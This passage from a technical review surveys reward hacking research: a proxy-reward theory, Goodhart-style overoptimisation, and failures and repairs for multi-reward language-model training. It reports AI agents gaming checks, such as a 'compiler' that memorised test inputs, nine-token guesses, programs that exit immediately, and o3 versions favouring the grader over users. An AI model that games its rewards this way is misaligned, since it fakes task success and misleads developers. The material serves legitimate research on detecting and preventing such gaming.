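*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in programming. It gave AI agents 30 tasks, from writing a small file parser to writing an operating system. The agents could see tests of each separate feature, but not the tests that combined features. Nearly all agents passed the visible tests, but weaker models failed more of the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores reflects both deliberate tricks, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, and ordinary bad engineering, where features work alone but not together. A weaker model's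 larger gap therefore need not mean that it looks for loopholes more often.

Greater strength can help an agent find loopholes, but it can also help it do the task properly. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested the second effect on language models that had learned to hack and then stopped. On easier problems, a model that solved enough of them without hacking did not start hacking again, but one that solved fewer did. Limiting how many correct answers counted in training brought the hacking back sooner.

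*EvalSafetyGap* does not infer a general effect of size from hacking rates across models, since the models also differ in training, prompts and design. Pan and colleagues avoided much of this problem by changing one thing at a time. Their results show that a reward that is tolerable with a weaker agent can become harmful with a stronger one, but they do not show how often this happens.

### What makes a pair of rewards hackable

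Theory can say when a proxy is safe for an agent of any strength. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for a policy's expected return under each reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

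If no such policies exist, raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. An unhackable proxy can still give equal returns to some policies whose true returns differ.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each room at 1, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. The owner might simplify the reward by leaving out the kitchen, or both the bedroom and the kitchen.

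| What the robot cleans | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable, since it scores the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is safe if the robot always cleans the same rooms. Slightly wrong weights can also be safe or unsafe. If the true values are [1, 1.5, 2], a proxy of [1, 1, 1] never reverses a ranking. If the kitchen is worth 3, it does, because the proxy scores the attic and bedroom together at 2 and the kitchen at 1, although the attic and bedroom are worth only 2.5 in total.

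The safe proxy, [1, 1, 0], stops being safe if the robot may choose at random. Suppose the robot cleans the attic with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. It averages 0.9 under both the true reward and the proxy. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy, so the true reward favours the kitchen and the proxy favours the random policy. The two rewards don't conflict in this way when the robot always cleans the attic, because the attic and kitchen then tie under the true reward.

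Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every finite environment. A policy's action frequencies are its coordinates in the flat-sided shape described for Deep Sea Treasure, and policies with equal return lie on a flat surface. If the surfaces for two rewards are at different angles, one return rises and the other falls in a wedge between them. A policy that sometimes takes every action can change slightly in any direction, including into that wedge.

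Some policy changes will raise the return under one reward and lower it under the other unless both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping keeps the ranking, so those changes are safe. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction.

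With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist, as the cleaning robot shows. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) recovers the main theorem as a special case of a broader one and corrects a detail of the result on finite lists. If all the policies' frequencies lie on one straight line, any reward ranks them in one order, in the reverse order or all equal, so no proxy can rank only some of them equal.

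This definition of hackability doesn't measure how likely or how harmful gaming is. A pair of reward functions counts as hackable even if their only disagreement is tiny or involves policies that no agent would ever learn. The definition also treats a low proxy return with a high true return the same as the reverse. A dishwashing robot could in theory get the first result by solving climate change and leaving the plates dirty, but Skalse and colleagues point out that training on dishes is very unlikely to produce that policy. They suggest counting only disagreements above a certain size, or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them.

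### Aims left out of the sum

A proxy that omits an aim can do much more harm when the aims compete for the same resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several quantities and a robot whose reward includes only some of them. They assume that:

- the person always prefers more of each quantity;
- a shared limit means that, once resources are fully used, more of one quantity requires less of another;
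- each quantity has a lowest possible value;
- the robot keeps improving its proxy until it reaches the highest possible value, or without end if there is none.

If the robot settles on a final state, every quantity omitted from its proxy must be at its lowest value. Otherwise the robot could reduce one further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

Their example is a website that recommends content and whose goals are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As an invented starting point, suppose the site has 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being.

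| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but the total value rises to 20 and then falls below where it started, so the results would look good to a designer who checked them halfway.

In this example, the loss is limited because the omitted aims cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if omitted quantities can fall far enough and no quantity can grow or shrink without end while the total value stays above some fixed level. The second condition excludes cases where two aims trade one for one and the person values them equally. Neglecting one aim then causes no loss, since each unit lost becomes a unit of the other. The theorem fits cases where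 further gains in the favoured aim are worth less and less while the sacrifices for them grow.

The assumption that optimisation never ends is also strong, since real agents usually stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the result to argue for updating the proxy as circumstances change, or for a reward that also accounts for changes in the rest of the world.

### When more optimisation starts to hurt

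People often describe a rise followed by a fall with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern with the same flat-sided shape, in which each reward corresponds to a direction. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one, moving along it from inside the shape improves both rewards at first. When the agent reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and follow the surface, and moving in the new direction may lower the true reward.

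An invented example has two frequencies, x and y, with x at most 2 and y at most 4. The proxy is 2x + y and the true reward is 2x − y. From (0, 0), the path that raises the proxy fastest leads to (2, 1), where the proxy is 5 and the true reward is 3. Since x can't go higher, the agent can increase the proxy further only by raising y. At (2, 4) the proxy is 8 and the true reward is back to 0.

Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping in time. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. Training should stop before the next step if

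(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

In the example, the angle is about 53 degrees, its sine is 0.8 and the proxy's vector (2, 1) has a length of 2.24, so the threshold is their product, 1.79. The proxy reward rises by 2.24 per unit of distance on the first stretch but only by 1 on the second, which is below the threshold. The rule stops the agent at (2, 1), just before the true reward starts to fall.

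The rule is conservative because it accounts for every possible true reward within the angle. If the true reward were x + 2y, which is only 37 degrees from the proxy, continuing would raise it from 4 to 10, but the rule would still stop at 4.

To see how common the fall is, they generated small environments with random rewards and increased the pressure to optimise by reducing a bonus for random behaviour. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often the fall happens with rewards that people write. Early stopping prevented the fall every time, but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. If the designer sets θ too low, early stopping is no longer guaranteed to prevent the fall.

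The geometry may also help explain the blocked slip road, if a larger network can reach corners of the shape that a smaller one can't. Karwowski and colleagues did not test this, since they varied optimisation strength, not network size.

In separate theoretical work, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies cases where the proxy's extreme errors are rare but very large, so the highest scores come mostly from errors rather than real success. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that optimisation remains useful if extreme successes are more common than extreme errors, but becomes useless and then harmful as large errors become more common.

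### Proxies that work only for familiar behaviour

Skalse and colleagues' definition rejects almost every proxy, so it can't separate a sensible choice from a silly one. Laidlaw and colleagues instead start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy:

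J(π, true) < J(π_base, true)

The correlation between average speed and short travel times depends on the choice of base policy. It is positive under human-like driving, but Pan and colleagues had measured it over runs of their own agents and found it negative on this task.

The definition suggests a repair, which is to keep the agent near situations that the base policy visits. The agent maximises

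J(π, proxy) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. The term χ² is large when the agent spends time where the base policy rarely goes. If an agent spends 10 percent of its time in a situation that takes up 0.1 percent of the base policy's time, that situation alone adds about 0.1 × 100 = 10 to χ². A weaker correlation calls for a larger penalty: √(1 − r²) is 0.44 when r is 0.9 and 0.95 when r is 0.3.

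Many systems penalise unfamiliar actions instead, but small differences in action can add up. A glucose agent that gives slightly less insulin each time acts much like the base policy at every step, yet the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. Pan and colleagues' detectors also compared actions and may have had the same weakness.

| True return | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
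|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 |
| Trained on proxy alone | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 |
| Trained on proxy with χ² penalty | −1,150 | −11.17 | −47,600 |
| Trained on true reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 |

The penalty prevented hacking in all three simulations. Agents trained with it achieved about 85 percent of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic and glucose, but only 11 percent in the pandemic. These results use the best penalty strength for each task, and choosing it required the true reward, which a designer wouldn't normally have.

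Liu and colleagues found that agents trained this way still sometimes entered situations that the base policy never visits, where the guarantee doesn't apply. The method uses a second network to estimate how unfamiliar a situation is, and that network had received too little training. They trained the network for longer and had the agent maximise its return under the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. Worst-case returns were better than with the earlier method, as expected because the new method optimises them, and true returns remained competitive.

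Another approach corrects the proxy itself. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) collect preferences between runs of the trained agent and runs of a reference policy, then use them to learn a correction to the reward. The method mainly lowers rewards that were too high, which suits cases like the blocked slip road. It beat the reference policy on all three tasks, although a program that knew the true reward, rather than people, supplied the preferences. Training for longer on the repaired reward did no harm in the traffic or pandemic tasks, but in the glucose task the agent eventually got worse again.

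## Language models trained on several rewards at once

A weighted sum of rewards can fail with language models, as it did in Deep Sea Treasure, even when every component measures something the designer wants. After a model has learned from text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning. On a maths problem, three programs may separately score the answer, the layout and the length, and the developers add up the scores. Two papers from autumn 2026 describe models whose total score kept rising while they solved fewer problems.

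### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Both papers mainly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method for language models. It treats a whole response as one action and repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, eight in both papers.
2. Each response i gets a single score Rᵢ, such as the sum of its components.
3. The method subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the response's advantage, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).
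4. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Here is an invented group of four responses:

| Response | Correct | Layout | Length | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, wrong layout | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.58 |
| Wrong answer, right layout | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.58 |
| Another wrong answer, right layout | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.58 |
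| Wrong answer, wrong layout | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.73 |

When several rewards are added into one score, responses with different reward vectors can get the same total. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this profile aliasing in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a model is rewarded equally for correctness, layout and length, in that order. A response that is only correct, [1,0,0], and one that only has the right layout, [0,1,0], both score 1, so the update treats them the same. A wrong answer with the right layout and length, [0,1,1], scores higher than a response that is only correct.

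Other weights move the ties without removing them. At 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, for example, [1,0,0] and [0,1,1] both score 1.5.

Such ties matter in practice. Qwen3-4B, one of the models that Yuan and colleagues trained, answered 56 percent of test problems correctly before training but used the required layout only 26 percent of the time, so at least 30 percent of its responses were correct answers in the wrong layout.

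### When the score rose and accuracy fell

In a run with equal weights, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 between steps 35 and 40, while the share of correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined reward for layout and length, which is the total minus accuracy, rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. The model gained about four points on these easy components for each point of accuracy it lost.

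Its responses also became much shorter, although the length component gives full marks to any response of up to 2,800 tokens (words or pieces of words). The score then falls to zero at 3,000 tokens, where the program cuts the response off. Short responses are safer because a response that reaches the limit loses its length score, leaves its answer block unclosed and so fails the layout check, and usually gives no final answer.

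Suppose the program cuts off a quarter of the model's careful attempts, which then earn nothing, and 60 percent of the rest are correct (the numbers are invented). If all three rewards have a weight of 1, careful attempts average 0.75 × (1 + 1 + 0.6) = 1.95. Quick guesses in the right layout that are correct 5 percent of the time average 2.05, so they score higher even though careful attempts are correct nine times as often. With a weight of 1.5 on correctness and 0.75 on each of the other two rewards, careful attempts would lead by 1.8 to 1.58.

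Once quick guesses are common, GRPO provides less training signal. If all eight responses to a prompt are short, well laid out and wrong, they all score 2 and every advantage is zero. If every problem were equally hard, 9 percent of groups would contain no correct answer at an accuracy of 0.258, and 47 percent would contain none at 0.090. Real problems vary in difficulty, so such groups are more common than these figures suggest.

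If only one of eight answers is correct and the seven wrong ones are well laid out, the correct answer gets a large advantage of 2.65 when its own layout and length are right. If its layout is wrong, its total reward ties with the others and its advantage is zero. Yuan and colleagues call the result a local optimum, because a response that passed all three checks would score 3. The delivery robot that stayed in its dock was stuck in a similar way.

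### Adjusting the weights during training

Their repair recalculates the weights as training goes on. Each component's weight is proportional to the product of three numbers:

- ln(1 + exp(5(m̄ − m))), which is large when the component's recent average, m, is below the mean m̄ of all the components' averages.
- 1 + s/m, where s is the component's standard deviation, which is large when the component is unstable.
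- ln(1 + exp(−5Δ)), where Δ is the latest change in m, which is large when the component is getting worse and smaller when it is improving.

The method then scales the weights so that they average 1. Suppose accuracy is 0.1, layout and length are both 0.95, and none of them is changing. If each component is scored as pass or fail, the weight on accuracy is about 2.87 and the weights on layout and length are about 0.07 each. A correct answer in the wrong layout now scores about 2.9, and a wrong answer in the right layout scores about 0.1.

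The table gives average results for Qwen3-4B on three sets of competition and textbook problems. The last column averages the other three.

| Training | Accuracy | Layout | Length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75, 0.75 | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 | 80.05 |
| Adaptive weights | **60.72** | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

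Training with equal weights left the model less accurate than it was before training. It still has a higher overall score in the paper than the model trained with adaptive weights, 75.35 to 66.75. That score, the average in the last column, weights the three components equally, as the training did. A developer who cared equally about all three would be right to prefer the less accurate model, and the result wouldn't be gaming. It counts as gaming because correctness matters more than the other components, and the equal weights didn't reflect that.

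The gain in accuracy is large, but its size is uncertain. The main results come from single runs with the best of the settings tested. With other settings, accuracy was as low as 54.5, still far above the result with equal weights but slightly below that of the untrained model. Two of the three problem sets also contain only 83 and 30 different problems. Yuan and colleagues repeated each problem 32 times, but this adds little evidence because the model answered without random sampling.

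The benefit also varied by model and task. A second maths model gained less from adaptive weights, with 18.6 percent accuracy compared with 15.9 percent under equal weights. In a task that rewarded correct answers and good citations, equal weights again favoured the easier component. For example, one response cited the right document and described a government department fluently, but omitted the requested name. Adaptive weights barely helped when the components were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together.

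The method gives more weight to whichever reward component lags behind, so a component that was hard to satisfy but unimportant would also gain weight. Yuan and colleagues note that their method doesn't check whether the rewards themselves are sound.

### Why the easy reward can win on average

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, offer a different explanation, in which the model isn't stuck at all because the easy behaviour really does earn the most. Their model has a main reward, such as correctness, and an extra one, such as brevity. Each is either 0 or 1. The agent chooses between two useful actions (a third action earns nothing):

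- The easy action always earns the extra reward. With probability η, it also earns the main one.
- The hard action earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns only the main reward with probability ρ, and nothing if that fails.

If η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the easy action averages 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 in total reward. The hard action averages 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.01. The easy action leads by 0.09, although it is correct 10 percent of the time and the hard action 91 percent. In general the lead is

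(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

which is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. The hard action sometimes earns nothing, whereas the easy one never does.

Li and colleagues proved that GRPO's average updates then push the probability of the easy action towards 1, wherever training starts. The theorem covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike, scores one success above none and never lowers the score for a second success. In one calculation, the agent initially chose the hard action 45 percent of the time and the easy one 5 percent. Training favoured the hard action at first, but after about 10,000 updates the agent chose the easy one 99 percent of the time.

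Better exploration would not help this agent, because the easy action already maximises the expected sum of the rewards. Real models may differ, since the theorem assumes fixed success rates and developers train models partly to raise them. A model that learned to solve every problem briefly would earn both rewards every time, but neither action in the theorem can do that.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

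To remove the easy action's advantage, Li and colleagues multiply the extra reward by the main one instead of adding it. Writing P for the main reward and A for the extra one, the gated reward is

P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0 however short it is, a long correct answer scores 0.5 and a short correct one scores 1. In the example above, the easy action now averages 0.1 and the hard one 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. A second theorem shows that GRPO's average updates then lead to the hard action for any positive λ, provided η < 1 and ρ > 0.

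The tests covered several language models. In one maths task, the extra reward went to responses under 200 tokens. In another, it went to negative final answers, which imitates a faulty grader because only about 5 percent of the correct answers were negative. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. "Solved" is the share of new problems that the model got right at least once in four attempts.

| Training reward | Solved, brevity task | Average length (tokens) | Correct and short | Solved, negative-answer task |
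|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 | 0.616 |
| Paid only if both succeed | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 | 0.051 |
| Constraint on the extra reward | 0.222 | 9 | 0.206 | 0.040 |
| Each reward normalised separately | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 | 0.021 |
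| Gated | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

With equal weights, the model gave bare guesses of about nine tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, a smaller model trained this way simply answered 1. The gated version worked through the powers briefly and got 4, which is right. (The untrained model's low score probably reflects the limit of 512 tokens, which most of its responses must have reached.)

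Two rows of the table suggest that the models also got stuck, as Yuan and colleagues describe. One rule rewarded only answers that were both correct and short. Guessing succeeded 20.5 percent of the time under this rule, while the gated model's responses would have succeeded 33.2 percent of the time. The model was therefore capable of a better policy but didn't learn it in training.

The constraint rewarded brevity only until about half the responses were short. The weight on brevity then fell to zero within about 20 steps, and the model trained on correctness alone, but it was still writing nine-token guesses at the end of the run. Removing a bad incentive may therefore come too late if the model has stopped writing the longer solutions it would need to learn from.

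In programming tasks, programs earned an extra reward for running fast. Qwen3-4B solved 35 percent of the problems when correctness and speed had equal weights, 59 percent when trained on correctness alone, and 60 percent with gating. When only programs that finished within 3 milliseconds earned the extra reward, models learned to write programs that exit immediately.

### What gating still leaves open

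The theorem's claim about any positive λ depends on the simplifying assumption that both actions are equally likely to earn both rewards. Suppose one policy is right 90 percent of the time but never brief, and another is right 60 percent of the time and always brief. With λ = 1, the first averages a gated reward of 0.45 and the second 0.6, so the less accurate policy scores higher. With λ = 0.1, the first averages 0.82 and the second 0.6. The choice of λ therefore still affects how much accuracy can be traded for brevity, though a wrong answer earns nothing. In the experiments, which used λ = 1, gating in the brevity task lowered the share of solved problems from 0.634 to 0.581 on Qwen3-4B and from 0.481 to 0.453 on a smaller model.

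The method also requires a choice of main reward. Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that changes its behaviour least. They reason that a reward that is easy to game pushes the model towards responses it would hardly ever have written before. This procedure selected correctness in every test, and the extra rewards changed the model's behaviour 2.8 to 23 times as much as correctness did. But the reward that changes behaviour least isn't necessarily the one developers care about most, and in many projects they could simply name the main reward themselves. The method can't yet handle tasks with several main aims.

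### Why a small weight may not protect the main reward

An alternative to gating is to keep the sum and give brevity a small weight. In the two-action example with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the hard action has the higher average reward whenever brevity's weight is less than 0.9 times the weight on correctness. In general, the ratio of brevity's weight to correctness's weight must be below ρ, so harder problems need a smaller weight on brevity relative to correctness.

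GRPO makes this less reliable because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight responses are short, and none is correct. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the short responses score 0.1 and the rest score 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the short responses an advantage of 1.73, the same as at a weight of 1 or 0.001. The weight affects the update only in groups where correctness also varies, which are rare on hard problems.

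The experiments fit this explanation. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 protected Qwen3-4B in the negative-answer task but not in the brevity task. In the negative-answer task on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, every weight Li and colleagues tried between 0.1 and 0.5 eventually made almost all answers negative, and lower weights only delayed this. Skipping the division didn't help when the weights were equal, which also fits the explanation, because equal weights favour the easy action anyway.

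The same problem could affect adaptive weights, which also stay above zero. Yuan and colleagues got good results with them under GRPO, but neither group tested the other's method, so it is unclear how well adaptive weights would work on the brevity task.

### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (2026) offers another repair: it normalises each reward within the group before adding them up, then rescales the totals across the whole training batch. In the group of four responses from the first table, one is correct and two have the right layout. Length adds nothing, since all four scored the same on it. Before the batch rescaling, the correct answer gets 1.73 for correctness and −1 for layout, or 0.73 in total, while each wrong answer in the right layout gets −0.58 + 1 = 0.42. This breaks the tie in favour of the correct answer, because fewer responses were correct than had the right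 layout.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) presents normalising each reward before summing as a way to keep different scores from becoming indistinguishable. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proposes a similar normalisation and proves that every reward then contributes evenly to training, so developers don't need to tune the reward scales by hand. Even contributions are still a choice of weights, though, and they don't suit a developer who cares mainly about correctness.

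Tests of the idea have had mixed results. *GDPO* reports better results than GRPO on both correctness and format in a task where the model calls software tools. In Yuan and colleagues' maths experiment, switching from GRPO to GDPO under equal weights raised accuracy from 37.5 to 52.5 percent, but the untrained model scored 55.9 percent. Combining GDPO with adaptive weights gave 57.2 percent. In Li and colleagues' experiments, MO-GRPO did as badly as the plain sum.

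Li and colleagues' calculations suggest one reason for the mixed results. With ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO ends up choosing the easy action when η is below about 0.18. Above that value, the outcome depends on where training starts. Separate normalisation may therefore be enough when the model often earns both rewards together, but fail when it rarely does.

Developers can also combine it with changing weights. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to judge other models' answers, with rewards for the verdict, the quality of the discussion, efficiency and format. The format score stopped improving after about 50 steps, while the others were still rising. The researchers set a target for each component and raised the component's weight while its score was below the target. These targets let developers express priorities, whereas Yuan and colleagues' basic method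 compares each component only with the average of all of them.

### A search agent's rewards

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, describes the same problem in a small model that answers questions by searching. The reward added scores for how closely the answer matched the reference and how well the retrieved text supported the answer, then subtracted penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

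At step 500, the agent answered about 26.8 percent of test questions exactly right. By step 1,000, this had fallen to 19.9 percent, although the training score had risen to about 0.5. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma first suspected that the length limit was cutting off responses, but after the limit was doubled, training collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma's repair is a smoother gate. If F is the answer's match with the reference, from 0 to 1, the reward is

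F + F × σ(F) × (the other components)

where σ(F) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ), with F in the exponent. The other components count for nothing when F is 0, for 31 percent of their value when F is 0.5 and for 73 percent when F is 1. A partly correct answer therefore earns part of the extra reward, which Li and colleagues' all-or-nothing version doesn't allow. Verma credits the gate with ending the gaming.

An agent trained only on F, without the extra components, searched far too often and collapsed by about step 600. A later run without the gate did not collapse but did worse. Verma also warns that a gate can't help a model that almost never answers correctly, because the extra rewards then never take effect. Such a model first needs worked examples, partial credit or easier problems.

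Four attempts to use GDPO on this agent failed to beat the gated sum. Verma attributes this to overlap between the reward components, since an agent that searches well also tends to support its answers better and to search more. But one run crashed and another ran out of memory, so the results are weak evidence against the method.

Verma also estimates that if the results of identical runs typically differ by about 5 percentage points, establishing a 5-point gain takes about 16 runs of each method. If Yuan and colleagues' results vary as much, their single runs are convincing evidence of the gap between 37.5 and 60.7 percent, but not of the gap between 57.2 and 60.7 percent.

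### Do models learn to seek reward itself?

A model can learn to write nine-token guesses without knowing anything about rewards. The guesses scored well, so training made them more likely. Researchers also want to know whether reinforcement learning teaches models to work out what their grader rewards and aim for that, a more general behaviour they call reward-seeking.

Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader, which suggests that the training had strengthened reward-seeking. The study compared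 stages of a single run, so it can't show whether adding several rewards together makes the effect stronger.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Combining several reward components in one task differs from training on several tasks. If the sum always includes brevity, a model can do well with a fixed habit of short guesses. If developers changed the components from task to task, that habit would work less often, and finding out what each grader rewards might help more. This extrapolates from the paper's prediction, and testing it would require comparing models trained on one fixed sum with models trained on many different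 ones.
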